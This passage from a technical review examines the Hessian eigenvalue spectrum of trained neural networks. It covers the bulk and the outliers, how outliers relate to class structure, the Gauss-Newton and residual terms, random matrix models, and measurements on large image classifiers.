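Counting outliers requires a rule for where they end, and the researchers use three. One cuts the sorted list of eigenvalues at the largest difference between neighbours, and another at the largest ratio. The third uses a threshold they chose by looking for the bend, or elbow, in a plot of the sorted eigenvalues. The rules can give quite different counts. For the list 10, 9, 3, 0.1, 0.0001, the largest difference is between 9 and 3, which gives two outliers, while the largest ratio is between 0.1 and 0.0001, which gives four. Someone looking for the elbow might well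 count three.

Each cell below gives the three counts in the order difference / ratio / threshold.

| Clusters (k) | Gradient descent, tanh | Gradient descent, ReLU | SGD, ReLU | SGD, ReLU, tenfold covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 / 3 / none | 3 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| 5 | 2 / 17 / none | 6 / 7 / 5 | 6 / 7 / 7 | 5 / 6 / 5 |
| 10 | 2 / 4 / none | 11 / 12 / 10 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 2 / 11 / 9 |
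| 20 | 3 / 4 / none | 4 / 21 / 21 | 2 / 3 / 21 | 20 / 21 / 19 |
| 50 | no result | 50 / 51 / 49 | 50 / 51 / 49 | 50 / 51 / 49 |

The claim holds best for ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, where a single threshold of 0.003 gives 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers. Across all 15 ReLU runs, the threshold rule gives a count within one of k in 13, the difference rule in 11 and the ratio rule in 7. However, the threshold rule requires the most judgement, and the people applying it knew k. With SGD and ten clusters at the original covariance, no rule gives a count close to k, though two come within one of k when the covariance is ten times larger.

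For tanh networks, the number of outliers does not match the number of clusters. The difference rule gives two or three outliers regardless of the number of clusters, while the count from the ratio rule jumps from 3 to 17 and then drops to 4.

The same table also lists the mean eigenvalue of every run, which we can use without a rule for counting large eigenvalues. (It gives the same number as the standard deviation, which cannot be right for a spectrum with large outliers.) Multiplying the mean by the number of weights gives the trace. For gradient descent with ReLU units, the trace is about 0.029, 0.064, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.64 as k increases, or close to 0.013 per cluster each time. In the tanh runs, it rises from 0.05 at k = 2 to 0.25 at k = 20. Total curvature therefore increased with the number of clusters in those networks, even though the large eigenvalues did not separate cleanly from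 the others. In the runs with the tenfold covariance, however, the trace decreases from k = 20 to k = 50.

The design is also flawed, because each added cluster came with its own output unit and 31 more weights, so the network grew from 4,022 weights to 5,510. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the number of outliers depends on the clusters in the data or the outputs of the network. Training on 50 clusters that share ten labels would separate these two explanations.

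Later sources state the claim with varying strength. In the slides *Over-Parametrization in Deep Learning* (November 2017), Sagun writes of "roughly k large eigenvalues". According to *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, the number of large eigenvalues often equals the number of classes. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers and a ninth value near zero for a large image classifier with ten classes, but these values come from a single ten-step Lanczos run, which can return only ten values.

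Arjevani argues that k Gaussian clusters produce k − 1 outliers, and also gives an example where classes cannot explain the number of outliers. In it, a network with one output learns to predict the sum of the positive parts of its inputs. This task has no classes, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The count plausibly reflects how many distinct things the network has to learn, which in a simple classification problem happens to be close to the number of classes.

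### Wider networks and larger batches

The 2017 paper's abstract restates two conjectures from the year before. The conjectures are that adding parameters merely scales the bulk when the data is fixed, and that changing the data affects only the outliers when the network's size is fixed.

Sagun and colleagues tested the first conjecture on 1,000 MNIST digits, using networks with one hidden layer of 10, 30, 50 or 70 units and between 7,960 and 55,660 weights. They plotted the largest eigenvalues by rank, and the four networks gave almost the same curve, with values up to nearly 0.1. At the left-hand end of the spectrum, they plotted each eigenvalue's position as a share of the total, and the curves again agreed. The largest network, with seven times as many weights as the smallest, therefore had about the same outliers but roughly seven times as many small negative eigenvalues.

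This result is clean but narrow, because all four networks had 8 to 56 times as many weights as training images. The extra near-zero eigenvalues could therefore have come from the shortage of images. Arjevani's experiments count against that explanation, because the bulk near zero persists when examples far outnumber weights.

The negative eigenvalues show that training did not end at a true local minimum, which has none. Sagun and colleagues had already remarked in 2016 that training stops where the gradient is small but not zero, so the final point is not strictly a critical point of any kind. In the width experiment, the negative eigenvalues were around −0.00005, about a thousandth of the outliers in magnitude. Moving a distance of 1 along such a direction lowers the loss by only 0.000025 through curvature. By the multiplier rule for quadratics, gradient descent with a learning rate of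 0.1 would need about 140,000 steps to double its displacement along that direction, which is longer than most training runs.

The second conjecture is too strong as worded. In the 2016 paper, replacing digits with random patterns changed the whole histogram, and neither paper shows a bulk that stays the same while the data change. The outliers don't depend only on the data either, since the training algorithm affects their size even when the data and the network are the same. When Sagun and colleagues trained with batches of 512 and of 10, the larger batches led to larger outliers. The top eigenvalues in those two spectra were of order 10, while the negative ones were only a few hundredths in size. The effect of batch size fits later work on stability, in which the noise of small batches keeps full-batch sharpness below the limit that gradient descent approaches.

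Architecture may also contribute to the split in the eigenvalues. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, on data balanced so that no direction matters more than another. They proved that the non-zero eigenvalues still split into two groups late in training, and that under uniform initialisation the ratio between the groups equals the number of layers. Uneven data is therefore not the only possible cause of a split. Depth probably explains little of what Sagun's teams saw, though, because it would produce a ratio of only two or three in networks with two or three layers of weights.

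The evidence supports two weaker claims. Adding weights to a small network mostly adds nearly flat directions. The number and size of the outliers depend strongly on the data, but they also depend on the optimiser and the architecture.

### One basin or two?

The last experiment in the 2017 paper is about the loss landscape on a larger scale and doesn't use the Hessian. A basin is usually pictured as a bowl around a minimum, separated from the next bowl by a ridge. This picture has a long history in neural networks. Sagun and colleagues cite a 1991 paper in which Bottou warned that large eigenvalues can make gradient descent get stuck at what only looks like a local minimum, and that the noise of SGD might help. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training ends in narrower basins than small-batch training and does slightly worse on new data.

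To test the picture, Sagun and colleagues trained a stripped-down AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used batches of 1,000 for 25,000 steps, then continued from the same weights for another 25,000 steps with batches of 32 and the same learning rate. They matched the number of steps rather than the number of passes through the data, because a small batch gives many more steps per pass. The first phase therefore made about 500 passes and the second made 16.

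Right after the switch, the loss jumped and the accuracy dropped. The network then recovered and ended with about 1% better accuracy than before. From the loss curve, it looks as if the noisier updates pushed the weights over a ridge into a better basin.

The team checked by evaluating the loss along the straight line between the two endpoints, A and B:

w(t) = (1 − t)·w_A + t·w_B, for t between 0 and 1

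Sagun and colleagues found no barrier between the two solutions, meaning no stretch of the straight line between them where the loss is higher than at both ends. A ridge between two basins would have produced one. Beyond the large-batch endpoint, on the side away from B, the loss appeared to rise steeply, as Keskar's account predicts. The loss had therefore risen and fallen along the optimiser's path between two points that a flat straight path connects. They concluded that the two solutions had been in one basin all along, and suggested that other seemingly separate solutions might be joined in the same way. They proposed studying the set of all weights with loss below a given level instead of individual basins.

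The observation is solid for this pair of endpoints, but the second run began where the first had finished, which made a connection between them more likely. Frankle and colleagues later found that two networks that share the early part of their training end up connected by a straight low-loss line (cited in Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*). Two networks trained from separate starting points would have been a harder test.

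The 2016 team had run a similar experiment. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting point, one with gradient descent and the other with SGD, and evaluated the loss on the line between them at every step. The loss stayed flat along the line even as the copies moved apart. They then started two SGD runs from different random points. To their surprise, the loss on the line between these runs also fell during training, but it was less flat than in the first experiment.

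A straight line between two solutions can also show a high barrier even when a path of zero loss connects them. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has zero loss wherever ab = 1, so (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both solutions. Halfway along the straight line between them, a and b are both 5.05 and the loss is about 600, but the loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 1. Choosing more extreme solutions can make the barrier arbitrarily high. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this can also happen in a family of multi-layer networks. Training settings also affect barriers, which shrank in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) when the batch size went up or the learning rate went down.

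Later work on curved paths has supported much of the 2017 speculation. By 2018 two groups had found low-loss curves between image classifiers trained from different random starts. But the optimiser does not necessarily move freely along such curves. Di Carlo and colleagues built them between CIFAR-10 networks and measured the Hessian along them. The loss stayed low, but the sharpness and the trace rose towards the middle. When they placed a network partway along a curve and let SGD move it only along that curve, it drifted back to the nearer end. It drifted faster with small batches and large learning rates, and in one stretch it drifted back even though the loss was slightly higher there.

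Mini-batch noise in SGD causes this. It keeps the weights jittering across the valley, and the same jitter raises the loss more where the walls are steeper. On average this pushes the weights towards the wider part, much as the swings across the valley e^(−x)y² moved gradient descent to a flatter region. "Basin" is therefore a fair description of where SGD stays, but not of the loss surface itself if the word means an isolated bowl.

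### Two suggestions for training

Sagun and colleagues ended the 2016 paper with two practical ideas. The first was to devise separate methods for the directions of the top eigenvalues. These outliers are few and limit the learning rate, so a method that handled them separately might take longer steps in the other directions. The second was to search along the flat directions for low-loss paths. The line experiments were a first attempt at this.

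Both ideas concern how to move through a given landscape and leave the training objective unchanged. Sagun and colleagues did not work out an algorithm for either, but in 2017 they pointed to promising results from Entropy-SGD, a method designed to steer training into wide valleys. Chaudhari and colleagues had built it partly on the observation that most directions are flat.

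## Why does the spectrum have a bulk and outliers?

Sagun's experiments showed how the spectrum responds to changes in the data, the network and the optimiser, but they did not explain why it splits into a bulk and outliers. Most explanations first use the chain rule to write the Hessian as a sum of two matrices. In trained classifiers, the outliers come from one of these matrices, and the bulk has several sources.

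### The Gauss-Newton and residual terms

Take one training example and a network with a single output f(w). The loss ℓ depends on the weights only through f, so its gradient is ℓ′(f)∇f. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f

Averaging over all examples gives H = G + R. The Gauss-Newton term G is the average of the first parts, which contain only first derivatives of the output. The residual term R is the average of the second parts, in which ℓ′ multiplies the output's second derivatives. For squared error, ℓ′ is twice the difference between the output and the target, so R is zero when every prediction is exactly right.

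The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² shows both terms. Its output is f = ab, so ∇f = (b, a), and ∇²f has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. G therefore has diagonal entries 2b² and 2a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab. R has zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries 2(ab − 1). At the minimum a = b = 1, R vanishes and G has eigenvalues 4 and 0. At the saddle a = b = 0, G vanishes and R has eigenvalues 2 and −2.

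Two features of this example hold more widely. If the loss is a convex function of the output, as the usual losses are, ℓ″ is never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues and all negative curvature comes from R. In a plain ReLU network, the output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, so the diagonal of ∇²f is zero except at the kinks. The eigenvalues of R then add up to zero, so R spreads the spectrum in both directions and the whole trace of the Hessian comes from G.

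A zero average gradient at the end of training is not enough to justify ignoring R, because the gradients of individual examples can still be nonzero. Sagun and colleagues dropped R by assuming that ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated across examples. In a network with an output bias, ℓ′ averages to zero wherever the average gradient is zero, so under this assumption the product of ℓ′ and ∇²f also averages to zero. They did not test the assumption.

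A classifier with K classes has K outputs, the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities p₁ to p_K. Each example's contribution to G is then JᵀSJ, where J holds the gradients of the K logits and S the second derivatives of the loss with respect to them. For the standard cross-entropy loss,

S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. In R, the factor multiplying each logit's second derivatives is the network's probability for that class minus the correct value, 1 or 0.

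### How many zeros does the number of examples guarantee?

Sagun and colleagues derive that, for a network with a single output, M weights and N training examples, G has at least M − N zero eigenvalues. G is a sum of N matrices of the form ∇f∇fᵀ, one per example. Each has rank one, meaning that it has curvature only along ∇f, so the sum has at most N non-zero eigenvalues. For example, with 5,000 weights and 1,000 examples, at least 4,000 eigenvalues would be zero.

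With K classes the guarantee is weaker, because each example can contribute up to K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, the rank of S. The rank is K − 1 rather than K because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The upper limit rises from N to N(K − 1), or 9,000 for the 1,000 MNIST digits in the 2017 width experiment.

| Hidden units | Weights | Zero eigenvalues guaranteed in G | Share of all eigenvalues |
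|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,960 | none | 0% |
| 30 | 23,860 | 14,860 | 62% |
| 50 | 39,760 | 30,760 | 77% |
| 70 | 55,660 | 46,660 | 84% |

For the smallest network the bound guarantees no zeros at all, yet its spectrum had much the same shape as the other three.

Sagun and colleagues keep the stronger bound by treating classification as a single-output problem, in which f is the probability p of the correct class and the loss is −log p. The chain rule allows this, but it moves most of the curvature into R. Suppose there are two classes, the only weight is the logit itself, and p = 0.99. The second derivative of the loss is then p(1 − p) = 0.0099, of which the first term contributes (1 − p)² = 0.0001 and R contributes 0.0098. For the smallest MNIST network, the bound guarantees that the first term has 6,960 zero eigenvalues, but that term may account for very little of the Hessian.

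More data should also remove the guaranteed zeros, but the bulk remains. Arjevani finds a bulk both when examples outnumber weights and in the Hessian of the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution and so has no finite N. Arjevani also reports many zero eigenvalues in cases where R is not small. Counting examples can therefore explain some exact zeros in over-parameterised networks, but not the bulk in general.

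Redundancy in the data can keep most eigenvalues small even when there are many examples. Suppose two examples have the gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The average of their rank-one matrices has rank two, but its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 because the gradients point in nearly the same direction. By similar reasoning, Sagun and colleagues argue that k tightly clustered classes should give around k large eigenvalues, however many examples each class contains. Confident predictions shrink the remaining eigenvalues further. With two classes, the curvature factor for a predicted probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.001 for one made with 99.9% confidence.

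### Flat directions built into the network

Some directions are flat whatever the data. In the two-weight network, doubling a and halving b leaves the output ab unchanged. Larger linear networks have many more such symmetries. For example, if a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, argue that the bulk consists mostly of these flat directions, which the network's nonlinear units make slightly curved.

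Their simplest network has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which makes 460 weights. Without nonlinear units, it can only multiply its input by a 3 × 20 matrix, so 60 numbers fully describe the function it computes. At the minimum, its Hessian has 60 non-zero eigenvalues and 400 zeros, and adding examples cannot change these counts.

Kühn and Rosenow studied the effect of a nonlinearity using leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 1 − ε. The network is linear at ε = 0 and has ordinary ReLUs at ε = 1. Its task was to reproduce the outputs of a second network of the same design, so they could compute the Hessian at an exact solution. As ε increased, most of the 400 zero eigenvalues grew in proportion to ε², but at ε = 1 they still lay below a small gap in the spectrum. Twenty remained exactly zero, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and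 dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the output. Three additional large eigenvalues appeared, one for each output. They arise because ReLU units never give negative values, so the gradients no longer average to zero and their mean adds curvature.

Kühn and Rosenow ran a harder test on a network with 410,880 weights and two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 to 53% accuracy. They rescaled the images so that 100 input directions had equal variance and the others had much less. Softmax leaves nine effective outputs, so a linear version of the network should have 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature, with the remaining directions forming a flat subspace. The real network's 900 leading eigenvectors lay almost entirely outside this flat subspace, except for nine outliers that overlapped with it more. A random vector would have 99.8% of its squared length inside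 it. They could compute only 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the 900 high-curvature directions, so the other eigenvectors, about 400,000 of them, must lie mostly in the flat subspace.

This is good evidence that symmetries organise the bulk of that network. However, the boundary falls at 900 partly because 100 input directions were kept, and the transition was gradual with the original image variances. Symmetries also matter much less in narrow networks. The same count gives only 895 flat directions out of 7,960 in Sagun's smallest MNIST network, including its biases. Most of that network's bulk must therefore come from the data, including the blank pixels.

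### Class means and the outliers

Neither a shortage of examples nor a symmetry makes an eigenvalue large, so the outliers need a different explanation. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) starts from the fact that the average of x² is the variance of x plus the square of its mean. G is the matrix version of the average of x², because it averages products of gradients without first subtracting their mean. So if the gradients have a large mean, G has a large eigenvalue even when the gradients hardly vary.

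For an example whose true class is c, let g be the gradient of the loss computed as if its label were c′. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, a later paper by Papyan, proves that G is the average of ggᵀ over all examples and all possible labels c′, with each label weighted by the probability the network gives it. This holds because the weighted products of the output errors add up to S.

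Every gradient now belongs to one of K² groups, one for each pair of true class and assumed label. Averaging within a group gives a cross-class mean. Averaging the cross-class means of one true class, leaving out the correct label, gives a class mean. G then splits into parts:

| Part of G | Eigenvalues it produces | Number for 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | outliers | up to 10 |
| Spread of the cross-class means around their class mean | a smaller cluster | up to 80 |
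| Spread of individual examples around their cross-class mean | the bulk of G | the rest |

A fourth part comes from the groups with correct labels, but their means are close to zero once training has converged.

A toy case without the cross-class level shows how means turn into outliers. Suppose the gradients have 1,000 dimensions and come from three classes of equal size. The class means are perpendicular to one another and each has squared length 9. Around them, the gradients vary with variance 0.01 in every direction. Averaged over unlimited examples, the matrix is

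G = ⅓(μ₁μ₁ᵀ + μ₂μ₂ᵀ + μ₃μ₃ᵀ) + 0.01·I

The eigenvalue along each class mean μ is 9/3 + 0.01 = 3.01, and the other 997 eigenvalues are 0.01. The spectrum therefore has a bulk and three outliers, one per class, even though the bulk eigenvalues sum to slightly more than half of the trace.

The same case shows why researchers disagree on whether K classes give K outliers or K − 1. If the three means point 120° apart in a plane, they cancel when added, and G has two eigenvalues of 4.51 and no third outlier. If the means share a large common component, the direction of the overall mean gives the largest outlier, as *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* proposes. *Hessian Surgery* predicts that the overall mean gives the smallest of the K outliers, possibly no larger than the bulk eigenvalues. Either pattern can occur, depending on how nearly the class means cancel.

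Papyan tested this account by subtracting one matrix from another and attributing any feature that disappeared from the spectrum to the subtracted matrix. The first test used VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, trained on MNIST. Subtracting G from the Hessian removed the outliers, while subtracting R left the outliers but shrank the bulk considerably. For a version trained on CIFAR-10, Papyan then subtracted the parts of G one at a time. Subtracting the class means removed the ten outliers, subtracting the cross-class spread removed a small cluster, and subtracting the within-class spread removed the main bulk.

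In the simple picture, the cross-class cluster lies between the bulk and the outliers, but in the CIFAR-10 test it lay below the bulk and was visible only on a logarithmic scale. More importantly, within-class variation accounts for G's bulk, but most of the full Hessian's bulk comes from R. The rank argument, the symmetries and the class structure mainly concern G, so none of them fully explains the Hessian's bulk when the network still makes errors.

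Subtraction also has a built-in weakness, since removing a matrix with ten large eigenvalues is bound to remove something large. Papyan's 2019 comparison is more demanding because it predicts numbers. The class means alone give a K × K matrix whose eigenvalues should match the outliers of G. They came close across three network designs, three datasets and twenty sample sizes, and the true outliers were always at least as large as predicted. (Papyan counts 18,000 training runs, but most of them served to choose learning rates.)

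The match depends on training. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the cross-class means grouped by assumed label at first, and by true class only from about the 18th pass through the data. The class means therefore explain the outliers of a trained classifier, but not why the gradients come to cluster by class.

### What random matrix theory adds

The toy case assumed unlimited examples. With a finite sample, random variation spreads the bulk out, and random matrix theory predicts by how much. The theory studies large matrices with random entries, whose eigenvalues follow regular patterns even though the entries don't. Two patterns matter here. If a symmetric matrix has independent random entries, its histogram of eigenvalues is a semicircle centred on zero. If a matrix averages the products of n random vectors in d dimensions, with variance σ² in each, its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur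 law and lie between

σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)², where c = d/n

When c is above 1, some eigenvalues are also exactly zero. With 4,000 examples in the toy case, c is 0.25, and the 997 small eigenvalues spread between about 0.0025 and 0.0225 instead of all equaling 0.01.

*Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Pennington and Bahri, 2017) models the two parts of the Hessian separately, with G as an average of random products and R as a symmetric random matrix whose size depends on the loss. According to *Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices* (2018), only R remains at a high-loss saddle, where half of the eigenvalues are negative, and only G remains at a global minimum, where none are. Between these extremes, the model predicts the share of negative eigenvalues from the loss. It also predicts that every point with zero gradient below a certain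 loss is a minimum. When few eigenvalues are negative, Pennington and Bahri predict that the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the loss, and their simulations agree.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the weights and data are independent and normally distributed, and that G and R are unrelated enough for their spectra to combine by a standard rule known as free addition. Training violates the first assumption immediately because it fits the weights to the data. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compared such models with the spectra of trained networks and concluded that the mismatch raises serious questions about the models' usefulness. The model also has no class structure, so it can't produce the outliers. It mainly explains why negative eigenvalues become rarer as the loss falls.

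Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, give up depth in exchange for exact results. Their models have no hidden layer, and their inputs are normally distributed around a mean μ, with correlations allowed. For logistic regression with all weights at zero and uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, an outlier separates from the bulk only if the squared length of μ, written ρ, exceeds √c. Its position is then

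λ = ¼ · (1 + ρ)(1 + c/ρ)

One experiment used 512 inputs and 2,048 examples, so c = 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5. With ρ = 0.8, the outlier predicted by the formula is at 0.591, just beyond the edge of the bulk at 0.5625. The squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and μ is only about 0.46, so the eigenvector is a noisy estimate of the signal's direction. Below the threshold, the data still have a mean, but it doesn't produce a separate eigenvalue.

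This threshold helps explain why there can be fewer outliers than classes. In the toy case with 4,000 examples, a class mean produces an outlier only if its squared length exceeds about 0.015. The means in that case have squared length 9, far above the threshold, but the mean of a weakly distinguished class would fall below it.

Liao and Mahoney also found that outliers and separate bulks do not always indicate classes. The bulk split in two when half of the input directions had four times the variance of the others. The model's weights can also create an isolated eigenvalue, sometimes below the bulk, that appears and then disappears as the weights grow. However, their theorems assume that the weights are independent of the training examples, which is not true of a trained model, and do not cover multi-layer networks. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) partly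 fills the gap by giving a computable threshold for when outliers leave the bulk at a given point in training.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, ask less of the theory. They take the outliers as given and calculate how sampling noise moves them. Their model of the Hessian on a batch of b examples is

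H_batch = A + s(b)·X

where A is the Hessian of the expected loss, X is random noise, and s(b) shrinks as the batch grows. The noise need not follow a semicircle. The central assumption is that its eigenvectors are spread evenly over all the weights, a property known to hold for many kinds of random matrix. If the noise does follow a semicircle of radius σ/√b, and A has only a few non-zero eigenvalues, then a true outlier θ appears at

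θ + σ²/(4bθ)

For example, let θ = 10 and σ² = 4,000. The measured outlier is 10.1 with a batch of 1,000 examples and 11 with a batch of 100. With a batch of 10, the noise extends to 20 and the outlier can't be distinguished from it. Outliers measured on small batches are therefore too large on average, and the smaller ones may be missing.

Baskerville and colleagues fitted a more general version of the formula to the top five outliers of three networks at many batch sizes. Before training, the fit was excellent for all three. At the end of training, it was good for a ResNet but failed almost completely for a VGG16. For a small fully connected network, it was poor after one pass through the data. Because the formula has several adjustable constants, the good fits support it only modestly. The failures show that at least one of its assumptions stops holding during training.

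### Exact symmetries and depth

Arjevani objects more generally to random matrix theory because its results hold for very large matrices, while the bulk and outliers already appear in networks with a few dozen weights. The theory also starts from an assumed distribution of matrices, so it can't explain what determines the spectrum at one particular minimum. Arjevani instead finds a slightly altered problem in which the Hessian has exact symmetries, and then undoes the alteration.

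Swapping any two classes in the toy case leaves the problem unchanged, so the three outliers must be equal. Changing the squared lengths of the means from 9 each to 10, 9 and 8 breaks the symmetry, and the outliers separate to 3.34, 3.01 and 2.68. For k Gaussian clusters, Arjevani constructs a symmetric version in which k − 1 of the Hessian's eigenvalues coincide and a large group is exactly zero. Restoring the original problem splits the k − 1 equal eigenvalues into distinct outliers and leaves the large group near zero. These symmetries belong to the Hessian, and the learned weights need not show them. Arjevani gives detailed results for three-layer ReLU networks and only brief sketches for deeper designs such as transformers.

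The split that Deng and colleagues proved for deep linear networks comes from depth. Their networks compute W_L…W₂W₁x, where L is the number of layers, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the data distribution. Several further assumptions make the problem as balanced as possible:

- The inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- The target is a linear map that carries r independent signals from input to output, all with equal strength.
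- The hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output.
- The layers start out balanced, with the same strengths in each, and already aligned with the target's signals.
- The learning rate is small, and the starting strengths of the r signals are close together.

Under these conditions R decays exponentially during training, and the eigenvalues of G depend on which layers can make input direction j affect output direction i through a small change to their weights. If the network already carries signals from j and to i, any of the L layers can do this. Their contributions add up, and the eigenvalue approaches L. If the network carries a signal from j but not to i, only the last layer can make the connection, and if it carries one to i but not from j, only the first layer can. In both cases the eigenvalue is 1. If the network does neither, at least two layers would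 have to change together, so a small change has no first-order effect and the eigenvalue is 0. The ratio of the larger non-zero eigenvalues to the smaller ones is exactly L when all r signals start with equal strength, and otherwise grows in proportion to L.

A simulation with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, 4 signals and 3 layers gave the predicted 16 dominant eigenvalues and 72 smaller ones, with a ratio of about 3 between the two groups. The network has 920 weights, so the other 832 eigenvalues are zero. Deng and colleagues call the 72 smaller eigenvalues the bulk, but most of the near-zero bulk in other studies corresponds to these zeros. They also added tanh units after every layer and tried depths from 2 to 7, and the ratio still followed the depth.

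Uneven data are not necessary for a split, but Deng and colleagues accept that they are sufficient. The data matter even in their own example, because the number of signals r, a property of the task, determines how many eigenvalues fall into each group. If the task used every input and output direction, and there were equally many of each, the smaller non-zero group would be empty, leaving no second group for depth to separate from the first.

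## Do the findings hold in large networks and language models?

Sagun's largest network had 55,660 weights. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) called it "highly unclear" whether the same spectrum would appear in networks with tens of millions of weights, and measured the spectra of some networks that size. A few months later, Ghorbani and colleagues measured networks trained on ImageNet. Both found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers. They also found features that had not been visible in the small networks. Evidence on language models is much weaker and dates mostly from 2025 and 2026.

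### Full-size image classifiers

Papyan trained the 28-million-weight VGG11 and the smaller ResNet18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The VGG11 spectra had a clear bulk and outliers, and Papyan judged by eye that the number of outliers was "arguably" the number of classes. The main plots make this count look clearer than it was, because Papyan's software extracted exactly as many top eigenvalues as there were classes before estimating the rest of the spectrum separately. The outliers themselves are real, since the extracted values lined up with the outliers from an ordinary Lanczos run in a comparison on ResNet18.

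The measurements contradict Sagun's argument for ignoring the residual term R at the end of training. In a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, R was never negligible. The Gauss-Newton term G grew until about the point where the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible compared with R.

R also looks different from the symmetric random matrix in Pennington and Bahri's model, whose eigenvalue distribution is a semicircle with a sharp edge. For a VGG11 trained on MNIST, Papyan found that the eigenvalues of R on test data were almost symmetric about zero, with long tails on both sides. Over the fitted range, their density fell as |λ|^−2.7, or as |λ|^−2.2 by a second method.

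### Negative curvature on ImageNet

Ghorbani and colleagues studied networks with about 460,000 weights or more, and most had over ten million. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum of a ResNet-32 at the start of training on CIFAR-10, but they disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In a network with ten million weights, the remaining 0.01% could be a thousand eigenvalues, so this figure doesn't show that there are only about ten outliers.

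Sagun and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues left at the end of training were tiny compared with the positive ones. This held on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 at the end of ImageNet training, Ghorbani and colleagues added up the absolute values of the eigenvalues on each side of zero, which they call the L1 energy. The total was 0.434 for the negative side and 0.449 for the positive side. The sums of the squared eigenvalues, which give large eigenvalues more weight, were 0.025 and 0.036. Negative eigenvalues therefore made up 41% of the squared total on ImageNet, compared with 12% on CIFAR-10.

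Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the earlier finding was an artefact of small datasets. A network can classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but even a much larger one still makes errors on ImageNet. Their explanation fits the decomposition of the Hessian, because all negative curvature comes from R, which persists while predictions are wrong. But the comparison changed the network, the images and the number of classes together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Papyan sometimes found negative eigenvalues on the smaller datasets too, after hundreds of passes through the data.

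The trace is also misleading on ImageNet because the positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel. It is less than 2% of the total L1 energy, so the network would look almost flat if judged by its trace alone.

### Batch normalisation and the outliers

Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the outliers depend strongly on batch normalisation, which subtracts each internal signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation, normally calculated over the current mini-batch. Doubling the weights that produce the signal then leaves the network's output unchanged, but halves the gradient with respect to those weights and quarters the curvature. Raw eigenvalues are therefore a poor basis for comparing networks with and without batch normalisation.

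To avoid this problem, the team used the ratio λ₁/λ_K, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and λ_K is the K-th largest for K classes. The ratio is large if K − 1 outliers are far above the rest. Removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-32 raised the ratio throughout training. Adding it to a VGG moved the outliers closer to the bulk, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet behaved the same way.

Ghorbani and colleagues then tested whether batch normalisation helps by suppressing outliers. Its inventors had noticed that training becomes slow and unstable when the mean and standard deviation come from the whole dataset, so if the explanation is right, outliers should reappear in that case. The team trained one ResNet-32 with the usual mini-batch statistics and another with full-dataset statistics, and strong outliers did appear in the second. These are the two networks from the first section that had nearly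 the same sharpness but trained at very different speeds. They differed in how far the top eigenvalues stood above the rest.

This is better evidence than the ablation alone, because the team predicted the result. It still doesn't prove that the outliers caused the slow training, since changing the statistics also changes the gradients and removes a source of noise. The proposed explanation, that outliers force a low learning rate and so slow progress along flat directions, is plausible. Those directions matter, since eigenvalues in a small interval around zero held almost half of the L1 energy in the ResNet-32 without batch normalisation.

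Outliers can remain under batch normalisation. Papyan's VGG11 used batch normalisation in place of dropout and still showed about one outlier per class. The ratio λ₁/λ_K may not reveal these outliers, because it stays near 1 when there are K of similar size. Saying that batch normalisation "suppresses" outliers therefore describes the size of the largest ones relative to the next few eigenvalues better than it describes their number.

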